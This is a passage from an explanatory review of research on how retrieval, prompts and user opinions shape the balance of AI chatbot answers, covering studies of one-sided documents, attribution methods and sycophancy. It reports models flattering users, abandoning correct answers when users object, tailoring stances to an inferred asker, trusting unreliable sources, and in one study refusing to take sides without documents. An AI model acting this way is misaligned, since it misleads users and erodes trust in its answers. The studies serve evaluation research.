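Neither measure depends on the views expressed in the pages. Suppose a search on free tuition returns ten pages from ten domains, eight in favour and two against. The J for domains is 1, but applying the same formula to the two stances, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, gives a J of 0.72. If all ten pages were in favour, the J for domains would still be 1, but H and J for stances would both be 0 (using ln 2 for the two possible stances). Conversely, a single encyclopedia article from one domain can explain both sides.

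Search engines often seem to return different sources with similar stances. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's and Bing's results for 100 queries and found an overlap score of only 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top results. Chowdhury and colleagues found that results from the same two search engines had very similar stances. The studies used different queries and numbers of results, so we can't combine their figures directly. But they suggest that switching search engines may change most of the pages near the top without changing the balance between sides.

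A high J for stances isn't always desirable either, since on a settled question it can lead to false balance.

### Similar answers from varied documents

Using more sources doesn't necessarily add content. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* measured how many of the main concepts for each query each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results covered 78% on average. GPT-4o with an optional search tool covered 71% but cited only about one link for every four answers, so much of its coverage must have come from what it learned in training. AI Overviews took 53% of their domains from outside Google's top ten results, but the generative engines as a group didn't cover more concepts than ordinary search.

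In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) tested whether retrieval leads a model to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. They generated ten answers to each of 100 political and social questions, split the answers into separate claims, and calculated the share that were distinct. They tested both standard retrieval and a version that used several search queries, selected less similar documents and shuffled their order.

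| Model | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | More varied retrieval | DIVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 39% | 46% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 34% | 44% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29% | 30% | 35% | 79% |

Standard retrieval made the answers more repetitive for three of the four models. More varied retrieval helped a little, but not nearly as much as DIVERGE, the researchers' own method. DIVERGE lists the viewpoints in the earlier answers, asks the model for a missing one, searches for documents on it, and has the model write the next answer from that viewpoint. The models could evidently produce much more varied answers, but mostly did so when the system told them to look for something new. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, for single answers, asking GPT-4o mini to be comprehensive helped far more than giving it ten search results.

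Repetitive answers can still be balanced. If a model gives the same three arguments for free tuition and three against in all ten answers, only 6 of the 60 claims are distinct, a score of 10%. If each answer instead makes one new argument for free tuition, the score is 100%, although every answer is one-sided. A trained habit of giving both sides in the same way each time would therefore lower the score. Hu and colleagues show that variety among documents often fails to produce variety among answers, but to explain a particular answer's balance, a tester still has to score the stances of both the answer and its documents.

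## Changing the sources and watching the answer

To measure evidence responsiveness, or whether documents shape answers, a tester has to replace the documents and keep everything else fixed. If the stance of the answers then changes by more than it varies between repeated runs with the same documents, the new documents caused the change.

### Accurate documents that all take one side

Yang and colleagues ran this experiment on 210 questions about 42 disputed topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. They started with a collection of about 52,000 documents, which already included arguments on both sides of each topic. They then added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all supporting one side, and made a second version of the collection with documents supporting the other side.

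A language model wrote the added documents from published arguments. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and found that each took a clear side and had sources that supported its claims. The experiment therefore tests the effect of one-sided selection, not of false information.

For each question, a search program passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an answer. GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (-1). The first column of the table gives the added documents as a share of all the argument documents on a topic, averaged across topics.

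| Share added | Average stance, supporting documents added | Average stance, opposing documents added | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | -0.129 | 0.12 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | -0.197 | 0.21 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | -0.234 | 0.27 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.35 |

The answers moved steadily towards the side of the added documents as the share of those documents grew. The last column uses the formula for evidence responsiveness, but it probably understates the full value because the five documents never all came from one side. At the highest share, the five included an average of 1.7 added supporting documents or 1.4 added opposing ones.

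Search can also magnify a tilt. The added documents made up 19% of the arguments in the collection, but on average they made up about 35% of the documents in the model's input when they were supporting and about 28% when they were opposing.

Yang and colleagues measured the steady rise only with Claude Opus 4.8. They tested four other models at the 18.9% share, and all four moved in the same directions. Half the difference was about 0.40 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 0.21 for Gemma 4 31B.

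The prompt probably made the answers follow the documents more closely than a chatbot's answers usually do. Its instructions were to use only the documents, to answer directly in three to five sentences, and not to refuse or describe the documents as insufficient. These rules suppress a habit of hedging and stop the model from adding missing arguments from what it learned in training. The experiment therefore shows that documents can change an answer's stance considerably when the prompt limits these other influences, but it doesn't measure how strong those influences are in ordinary use.

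### Balanced documents and balanced instructions

Yang and colleagues also tested a way to correct the tilt. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The program selects the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one. If there are too few of one type, it searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank.

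They tested this fixed mix and a balancing instruction, separately and together, to compare the effect of balanced documents with that of a request for balance. The instruction warned that the documents might be unbalanced and asked the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's average stance at the 18.9% share.

| Documents supplied | Even-handed instruction | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Gap |
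|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five results | No | +0.373 | -0.325 | 0.698 |
| Top five results | Yes | +0.256 | -0.291 | 0.547 |
| Fixed mix | No | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |
| Fixed mix | Yes | +0.024 | +0.019 | 0.005 |

The instruction to give balanced answers reduced the gap by 22% on its own, while the fixed mix of documents alone reduced it by 84%.

This comparison puts the instruction at somewhat of a disadvantage. To balance one-sided documents, a model needs the other side's arguments, but the prompt told it to use only the documents. A similar instruction doubled the share of neutral answers in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, where the model could use what it had learned in training.

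The published 95% confidence intervals roughly indicate whether the averages near 0 come from neutral answers or from one-sided answers that cancel out. If half of Gemma's 200 scored answers had been supporting and half opposing, the interval would have been about 0.28 wide. With the fixed mix and the instruction, the actual interval was only 0.07 wide when the added documents were supporting, so most of Gemma's answers were probably neutral. Claude Opus 4.8's interval was 0.18 wide, which suggests a substantial minority of its answers still took a side.

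*Maximal marginal relevance*, a common method for varying search results, was less reliable. It selects documents that match the question but differ from those already chosen. When Yang and colleagues added opposing documents, this method selected slightly fewer of them than the fixed mix did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but the answers leaned further towards the opposing side (-0.148 against +0.038). The stance of the whole set therefore matters more than the number of added documents in it. When they added supporting documents, the two methods did not clearly differ.

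The fixed mix depends on correct labels. For one question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier mistook their negative tone for opposition to the machines. The program recorded a mix of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, but the model actually received four supporting documents and one neutral one. Its answer supported the machines, so an auditor relying on the recorded labels would have wrongly concluded that the model had ignored balanced evidence.

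Balanced selection also helped when nobody had added any one-sided documents. With the fixed mix and the instruction, GPT-5.4's rating of how well answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two human raters saw smaller improvements of about 0.3 and 0.4 points in a sample of 49 pairs. Yang and colleagues changed the documents and the instruction together, so we can't tell which produced the improvement.

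### What mix should a system retrieve?

The fixed mix gives each side two documents, however many people or studies support it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that answers to questions of opinion should instead represent views in proportion to how common they are.

The argument starts from two kinds of uncertainty. A question about the corporate tax rate has one answer, and more evidence should reduce our uncertainty about it. Statisticians call this *epistemic uncertainty*. A question about what small business owners think of tax policy has no single answer, because the owners disagree. More evidence clarifies that disagreement but doesn't remove it. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, and a system that leaves it out of an answer misrepresents the people it describes.

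Agrawal and colleagues examined 36 datasets for testing retrieval systems. Only one tested how well a system summarises opinions, and two tested whether it finds different perspectives. The rest were built on the assumption that each question has a correct answer. Developers who optimise for such tests have little reason to preserve disagreement.

The *Wasserstein distance* can measure how well retrieved documents represent a collection. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose half the documents on tuition are in favour (+1) and half are against (-1), but a search returns 80% in favour. To match the collection, 30% of the results would have to move from +1 to -1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A perfectly representative search would score 0.

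Their own system uses a language model to split each document by subject before indexing it, and to label the opinion expressed about each subject. Compared with ordinary retrieval from the same texts, it reduced the gap between the sentiment of the retrieved documents and that of the whole collection by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 24% to 48% for reviews of three hotels. In a blind comparison of 48 pairs of answers about the forum, five of the researchers' colleagues preferred the new system's answers 79% of the time.

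These results suggest that better retrieval can noticeably improve answers about opinions. But the researchers chose subjects on which opinions were mixed, so the improvement on an average question may be smaller. Some of the improvement also came from splitting the documents. With one of the labelling models, splitting alone produced a wider spread of sentiment than splitting and labelling together.

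The two targets can lead to quite different inputs. If 80% of the documents on tuition are in favour, a proportional system would select four in favour and one against, while the fixed mix would select two in favour, two against and one neutral. Proportional selection is better for a question about what people think, if the collection represents them. Sellers with complaints may post more often than satisfied ones, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a collection can be a biased sample.

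Neither the fixed mix nor the proportional one accounts for the quality of the evidence. On a settled factual question, the fixed mix could create false balance, and the proportional mix could repeat a popular mistake. Yang and colleagues brought answers close to neutral, but they tested only questions without a widely accepted answer, so their result isn't a reason to use the fixed mix for every question.

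### Putting arguments directly into the input

In their MillStone benchmark, Triedman and Shmatikov removed the search step and put human-written arguments directly into the model's input. They took 107 issues and about 1,000 arguments from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. The questions had neutral wording, so no user's opinion could influence the answers. The models received no arguments, arguments for only one side, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers for each side.

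Some answers changed almost completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on taking down historic statues when given no arguments. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. If the remaining 2.8% of answers were in favour, its evidence responsiveness on this issue was about 0.97.

A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when all the arguments were against it. When the researchers included one argument in favour, the share of negative verdicts fell to 6.7%. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted the stance by more than 50%.

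The models were more flexible on some issues than on others. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. Every model tested on all 107 issues had some where one-sided arguments didn't shift its answers. Occasionally the arguments had the opposite effect. For example, arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B about 12% more likely to support one.

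Triedman and Shmatikov combine these shifts into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, but the score is hard to interpret. Their formula compares the size of the majority before and after the arguments, so, taken literally, it would count a complete reversal, from 100% in favour to 100% against, as no change. Their worked example instead compares the shares in favour, which would make the same reversal the largest possible change. The results for individual issues are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

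Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose a side when the input contained no arguments, with refusal rates of 83% on gun control and 74% on reparations for slavery. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it to refuse. The refusals disappeared when the input contained any arguments, even equal numbers from both sides.

This suggests that a trained reluctance to take sides can depend on whether the model has documents. A tester who measured this reluctance only without retrieval might greatly overestimate its effect in a chatbot that searches the web. The prompt also required a choice between two positions, so refusing was the only way to stay neutral. Opus 4 might have responded to mixed arguments with a balanced answer if the format had allowed one.

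The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't describe current chatbots. But they do show that one model can respond to evidence much more on some issues than on others, so an average over many issues may be a poor guide to its answer on a particular question.

### Repetition and order

A careful reader should give more weight to several independent sources than to one source repeated several times. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models do this. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web passages for each.

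On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all contradicted its original answer. In one condition the passages came from different documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Different passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
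| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Repetition changed more answers than independent support did in all four models. For Llama, different passages changed more answers when there were only one or two of them, but paraphrases changed more as the number grew.

Passage quality may explain part of this effect. An automated grader rated about three-quarters of GroupQA's passages as weak, and a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than the original web text. But independent confirmation should still have had some effect on a model that gave weight to it, and the results show little sign of that.

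The order of the documents had a smaller effect. When Llama received one passage on each side, it was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting that answer came first. Testers should therefore vary the order, or they may mistake an effect of position for an effect of stance.

When the input already contained one passage for each side, the models needed more additional passages to change their answers. The advantage of repetition also shrank, although this was consistent only for Llama. Retrieving both sides may therefore protect an answer against a website that publishes the same claim on many pages.

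Naphade also reports that larger models change their answers less, but the evidence is weak. Naphade gives an average shift in the probability of "yes" of 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and defines this measure so that upward and downward shifts don't cancel out. But both values are close to the models' net changes (0.681 to 0.688 for Llama, and 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek), as if the shifts had cancelled out. A curve fitted to ten models implies a much milder decline, from 0.18 at one billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion, and model size explains less than half of the variation.

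### Finding the documents that mattered

Replacing all the documents shows whether they affect answers in general. To explain a particular answer, a tester needs to know which of its documents affected it. The simplest way to find out is *leave-one-out attribution*.

1. Save the question, the instructions, the documents and the answer.
2. Remove one document and leave everything else as it was.
3. Calculate how probable the original answer is with the remaining documents. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, generate several new answers and average their stances.
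4. Subtract this score from the score with all the documents. The difference is the removed document's effect.
5. Put the document back and repeat the process for the next one.

Suppose a system's answers on free tuition have an average stance of +0.4 when it is given five documents. Removing a report on student debt lowers the average to +0.1, so the report's effect is +0.3. Removing a study of the costs instead raises the average to +0.6, so the study's effect is -0.2. If removing a newspaper article changes nothing, its effect is 0, even if the answer cites it.

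The same method can test citation faithfulness one sentence at a time. If the answer cites a government report for the claim that free tuition would cost billions, the tester can remove the report and recalculate the probability of that sentence. If the probability falls sharply, that suggests the report shaped the sentence. If it barely changes, the model could have written the sentence from another document or from what it learned in training.

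Leave-one-out can fail when documents repeat each other. If two pages make the same argument, and either is enough to raise the answer's stance from 0 to +0.6, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Both pages therefore get an effect of 0, although together they account for the whole change.

A tester can deal with this by removing random *groups* of documents, scoring the answer each time, and fitting the equation

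score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if document i is present and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the document's estimated effect. The tool ContextCite uses this approach. In the example of the two repetitive pages, the stance averages 0.6 in runs that include the first page and 0.3 in runs that don't, because half of the runs without the first page include the second. The first page's weight is the difference, 0.3, and the second page's weight is the same.

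The constant w₀ estimates the score with no documents, so it roughly measures what the model's training and instructions contribute. Running the question without documents is a better check, because the equation assumes that the documents' effects add together, and often they don't. In the example, the equation predicts a stance of +0.15 with neither page, but the true value is 0.

Asking the model which document mattered is easier but much less reliable. Naphade gave Llama 3.1 70B the documents for 200 questions and asked which one would have the most impact if removed. Its choice matched the leave-one-out result on only 26% of the questions. Random guessing among nine documents would match about 11%, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough for an audit. Some of the mismatches may be unimportant, because when no single document has much effect, which one ranks first is almost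 arbitrary.

### When an answer plays down a conflict

Balanced wording can suggest a dispute where there is none, but an answer can also understate how much its sources disagree. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) examines this using 3,602 questions, each based on several medical sources. It distinguishes *substantive* conflicts from *apparent* ones, such as when two trials of a drug seem to disagree only because one studied children and the other adults.

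The models recognised compatible evidence 80.5% of the time. But they classified 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent, and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible. A chatbot that mistakes a substantive conflict for an apparent one may tell a patient that the studies fit together once we consider the details, when they contradict each other.

Classifying a conflict is a different task from writing an answer, so these figures don't show how often ordinary medical answers hide a disagreement. Models can also detect a conflict and still be influenced by repetition. In Naphade's tests, they detected contradictions between documents about 90% of the time. A reader therefore can't assume from a confident answer that the sources agreed.

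### Evidence responsiveness and gullibility

A model that changed its answer to match any document it was given would get a perfect score for evidence responsiveness. A tester therefore needs questions with known answers to distinguish good use of evidence from uncritical acceptance. *HealthContradict* (2026) provides 920 such questions about health. Each comes with two contradictory documents and an answer supported by scientific evidence, so a tester can supply the correct document, the incorrect one or both.

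*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that correct documents made the answers of six open models more accurate, while incorrect documents made them much less accurate. Reversing the order of two contradictory documents also changed some answers.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues likewise observed in *Not All Citations Are Equal* that medical models systematically favor retrieved sources over their own knowledge when the two conflict, even when the sources are unreliable.

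There is a reasonable defence of this behaviour. Developers add retrieval because a model's training is incomplete and goes out of date. If a government abolished tuition fees last month, a model that relied on its training instead of a current news report would give the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also told their models to use only the documents, so the models were following instructions, which doesn't necessarily mean they would accept whatever a document says. But this defence is weaker when a system presents an answer as a fair view of the whole question without mentioning that it relied on five documents.

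The right amount of responsiveness depends on how much the model already knows. As a simplified example, suppose that its background knowledge is worth as much as m documents with an average stance of b, and that it receives n new documents with a stance of s. If it weighs them all equally, its answer has a stance of

(mb + ns) / (m + n).

Changing s from +1 to -1 gives an evidence responsiveness of n / (m + n). With five new documents (n = 5) and no background knowledge (m = 0), this is 1. With background knowledge equivalent to 45 documents (m = 45), it is 0.1. A model should therefore respond strongly to documents about last month's posts on a sellers' forum, but only slightly to five web pages about the age of the Earth. Even on tuition, five pages that repeat familiar arguments should have little effect on a well-informed answer.

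Low responsiveness therefore doesn't prove that a model has a trained habit of hedging. The table gives hypothetical results for three models asked whether vaccines cause autism. Decades of research have shown that vaccines don't.

| Model | Stance with documents claiming a link | Stance with documents denying a link | Evidence responsiveness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | -1.0 | 0.9 | Gullibility |
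| B | -1.0 | -1.0 | 0 | Sound background knowledge |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Trained hedging |

Models B and C have the same evidence responsiveness, but B is right both times and C gives a false impression of balance both times, so they can only be distinguished by their individual stances.

This method works less well for questions of value. If a model's answers on tuition stay at 0 whatever documents it receives, it may be hedging by habit, or it may have learned strong arguments on both sides that the documents give it no reason to abandon. Coverage helps somewhat, since an informed answer should include specific arguments that the one-sided documents left out. The test has to let the model use information from outside the documents, which Yang and colleagues' prompt didn't.

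A tester can also compare responses to strong and weak documents that take the same side. A model that uses evidence well should change its answer more after reading a large, careful study than after reading an anonymous blog post, while a model that ignores the quality of evidence would change its answer about equally after both. Deciding which documents are strong is difficult. Naphade had automated graders rate the strength of GroupQA's passages, but left the ratings out of the experiments because they were too subjective.

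## Testing whether the balance follows the user

Suppose a chatbot gives both sides when someone asks whether university should be free. The user asks again, adding "I think it should be", and the chatbot now argues only for free tuition. If it had the same documents both times and repeated runs give the same result, the first answer was balanced partly because the user hadn't taken a side. Researchers who study sycophancy test for this by changing only the user's stated view.

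The approval explanation also predicts how a model will answer users who state no view, so a tester should include them. Suppose two models both average +0.6 with supporters of free tuition and -0.6 with opponents. With users who state no view, the first averages 0 and the second +0.5. Both have a user responsiveness of 0.6, but only the first gives balanced answers when nothing in the input shows the user's opinion.

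### How preference training came under suspicion

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency (recounted in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

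Chatbot sycophancy became widely known on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

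OpenAI noted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A two-sided answer is one way to offend as few of them as possible.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They use the same training objective as the earlier calculation about hedging, in which a bonus of 0.5 multiplied the odds of hedged wording by 148. If the same bonus rewarded agreement instead, it would push the model toward whichever side the user holds. A model that started out arguing for free tuition half the time would argue for it in 99% of its answers to supporters and under 1% of its answers to opponents. With equal numbers of each, its average stance would still be 0, so a test that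 averaged over users would make the model look balanced even though nearly every answer sided with the user.

Training can make a model agree with users more often even when corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0.5, while answers that agree score 2 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.1. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 1), training lowers the odds of agreement by a fifth. With a weak penalty (β = 0.2), training raises those odds about 90-fold, because it concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 2.

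Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

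Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture, since thumbs-up ratings come from the users who asked the questions, but one episode can't confirm it.

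Preference data can also increase sycophancy without visibly rewarding agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

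Much of the increase came from pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. An automated judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of all the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. The trained model apparently picked up a trait of the model that wrote the preferred answers, even though the answers didn't show it.

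Blank and colleagues tested only small models on factual questions and didn't examine whether a hedging habit can spread in the same way. If it can, someone who reads a developer's preference data might find nothing that explains a balanced tone.

### Influence and firmness

Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy exists before preference training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models are generally much less swayed by misleading hints than their aligned versions. Yao and colleagues argue that such comparisons don't separate how strongly a hint affects a model from how firmly the model held its original answer.

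They separate the two with a pair of measurements. The *gap* is the model's lead for its own answer over the one the user suggests:

gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer).

The *push* is how much the user's suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%, a gap of about 2.1 in natural log probability. Another model gives its own answer 98% and the suggested answer 0.5%, a gap of about 5.3. If the user's suggestion shifts both gaps by 3 toward the suggested answer, only the first model changes its answer, although the user influenced both equally. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the second model resistant to sycophancy.

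Yao and colleagues applied these measurements to 13 versions of five small open models. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger. As a result, a suggestion placed before the question often changed fewer answers, even where its push was no weaker.

The results were different in conversations. When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept it. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, models with later training switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. This suggests that pretraining teaches models to treat a claim in the input as evidence, and that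 later training teaches them to give way when a user objects.

Yao and colleagues also included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B," which doesn't endorse B as the answer. It still moved models towards B at least half as much as a professor's claim that B was the answer. A tester who adds "I think university should be free" should therefore also try a message that mentions the view without endorsing it, such as "Some people think university should be free." Otherwise, the tester may mistake the effect of the words themselves for an effect of the user's opinion.

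### The user that a model infers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether standard political questionnaires reveal something about the user even when the user states no opinion. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans'.

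Some versions began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

| Person asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | Models said the person wanted the Democrats' preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% | 75% |
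| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models crossed the midpoint. The progressive sentence raised the share by only 10 to 17 points.

The average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left (0.081 against 0.010 in Wasserstein distance). That ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is so small. As a check, Törnberg and Schimmel fitted a statistical model to the individual answers and got a ratio of about 13. When they averaged four answers to each question, the leftward shift in distance from Democrats disappeared, so there was no meaningful ratio. It's safer to say that every model moved much further right than left. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already answers like a Democrat has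 little room to move left.

The phrase "As a conservative Republican" is also ambiguous, because a model could treat it as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions probably explains part of the shift. They doubt it explains all of it, because the models usually named the Democrats' answer as the one the asker wanted even when the prompt didn't say who was asking. A model would be less likely to see a request to role-play if the prompt began with "I'm a conservative Republican" and asked the question in a separate sentence.

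A prompt with no stated identity can still suggest who is asking, although many tests treat it as neutral. When the researchers asked the models who was likely to be asking, 94% of the models' descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% gave the multiple-choice format as a reason. The format of a test can therefore affect its result even if the questions are worded neutrally.

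It's less clear that the models leaned left *because* they inferred a left-leaning researcher. They rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Their answers also shifted by at most 0.035 when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, compared with 0.47 for the conservative asker on the same questions. But these askers still mentioned surveys or homework, so the experiment didn't fully remove the impression of a test.

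Törnberg and Schimmel's questions didn't invite a two-sided answer, but their result suggests how one system could lean left on questionnaires and sound balanced in conversation. In the approval calculation based on Stray and colleagues' ratings, a liberal answer gets more approval than a two-sided one only if the user is more than about 78% likely to be liberal. If we loosely treat the 75% in the table as that likelihood, a system optimized for approval would give the liberal answer when it had to pick a side and the two-sided answer when it could write freely.

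A tester should therefore treat a prompt that says nothing about the user as one more condition, not as a neutral baseline. For the tuition question, the tester could compare a bare question with the same question from a student, a parent, a taxpayer and a self-described researcher, then report the average stance for each. Using the casual wording of real users would also help, because a model might give balanced answers mainly when a prompt looks like an audit. Törnberg and Schimmel didn't test this, but their findings make it plausible.

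### Sceptical users and settled science

If models favour answers that the user will approve of, they should shift towards false balance when a user doubts a settled scientific finding. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with 135,000 responses from three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The content of each question stayed the same while the user's attitude varied between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical.

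On climate change, Cheon's main test, none of the models shifted to false balance when the user was sceptical. Llama became more assertive, and its rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus roughly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and its rate of such phrases rose by 0.054. Mistral barely changed. A user who was merely concerned had almost no effect on any of the three, so the models seem to have responded to the scepticism in particular.

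Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so Cheon also had another model compare Llama's answers to neutral and strongly sceptical users. That model rated the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, which confirms the direction of the change but suggests that it was often slight. An automated judge that scored each answer separately found almost no false balance at any level of scepticism.

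Llama's answers moved away from the user's view, so its user responsiveness is negative. A tester should keep the sign when averaging, because absolute values would make a model that moves away from the user's view look sycophantic.

The effects varied by topic. With a sceptical user, Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly (a change of +0.133 in the phrase rate) but vaccine myths slightly less strongly (-0.050). Qwen stated the facts more firmly on both topics, by almost the same amount (+0.065 for climate change and +0.061 for vaccines). A test on one scientific topic may therefore give the wrong impression of a model's behaviour on another.

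Longer conversations changed the results again. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54 on a scale up to 3. But its statements of fact became less assertive by 0.38 points, while its rebuttals of myths became more assertive by 0.50. Qwen became less assertive by 0.22 overall. Mistral, which hadn't reacted when the user sent only one message, became more assertive by 0.17. Cheon used only a few questions for this part, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

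Cheon argues that Mistral seemed robust only because it failed to register the user's scepticism. A probe of the models' internal activity distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical prompts every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. However, the confidence intervals imply only about 50 test examples per model. Mistral also reacted once the scepticism had built up over several messages, so it must have registered some of it.

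Cheon's results count against the approval explanation for settled science, at least in these models. They don't show what happens on tuition, where a model can agree with either side without contradicting a known fact. Törnberg and Schimmel covered questions of value but used multiple choice, while Cheon's main results cover free-form answers but only on questions of fact. A direct test of the approval explanation would need a model's free-form answers to questions of value, asked by users who state different views.

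### When the user and a document disagree

A chatbot with search often receives one claim from the user and another from a document. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared how strongly the two influenced 27 models. They placed a short claim, either right or wrong, before multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and mathematics, and attributed it to the user or to a document. Some prompts contained one claim from each.

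The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from the user or from a document raised the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o mini on the everyday questions, a correct claim multiplied the odds by about 12 when it came from the user and by about 18 when it came from a document. Documents had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, but the average ratio of user influence to document influence was 0.895, so the preference for documents was usually mild.

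Later training made the models rely more on documents relative to users. The ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models, which had relied more on users before, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that later training makes models give in to users, but those models gave in when a user objected to an answer they had already given, whereas Li and colleagues placed all the claims before the question.

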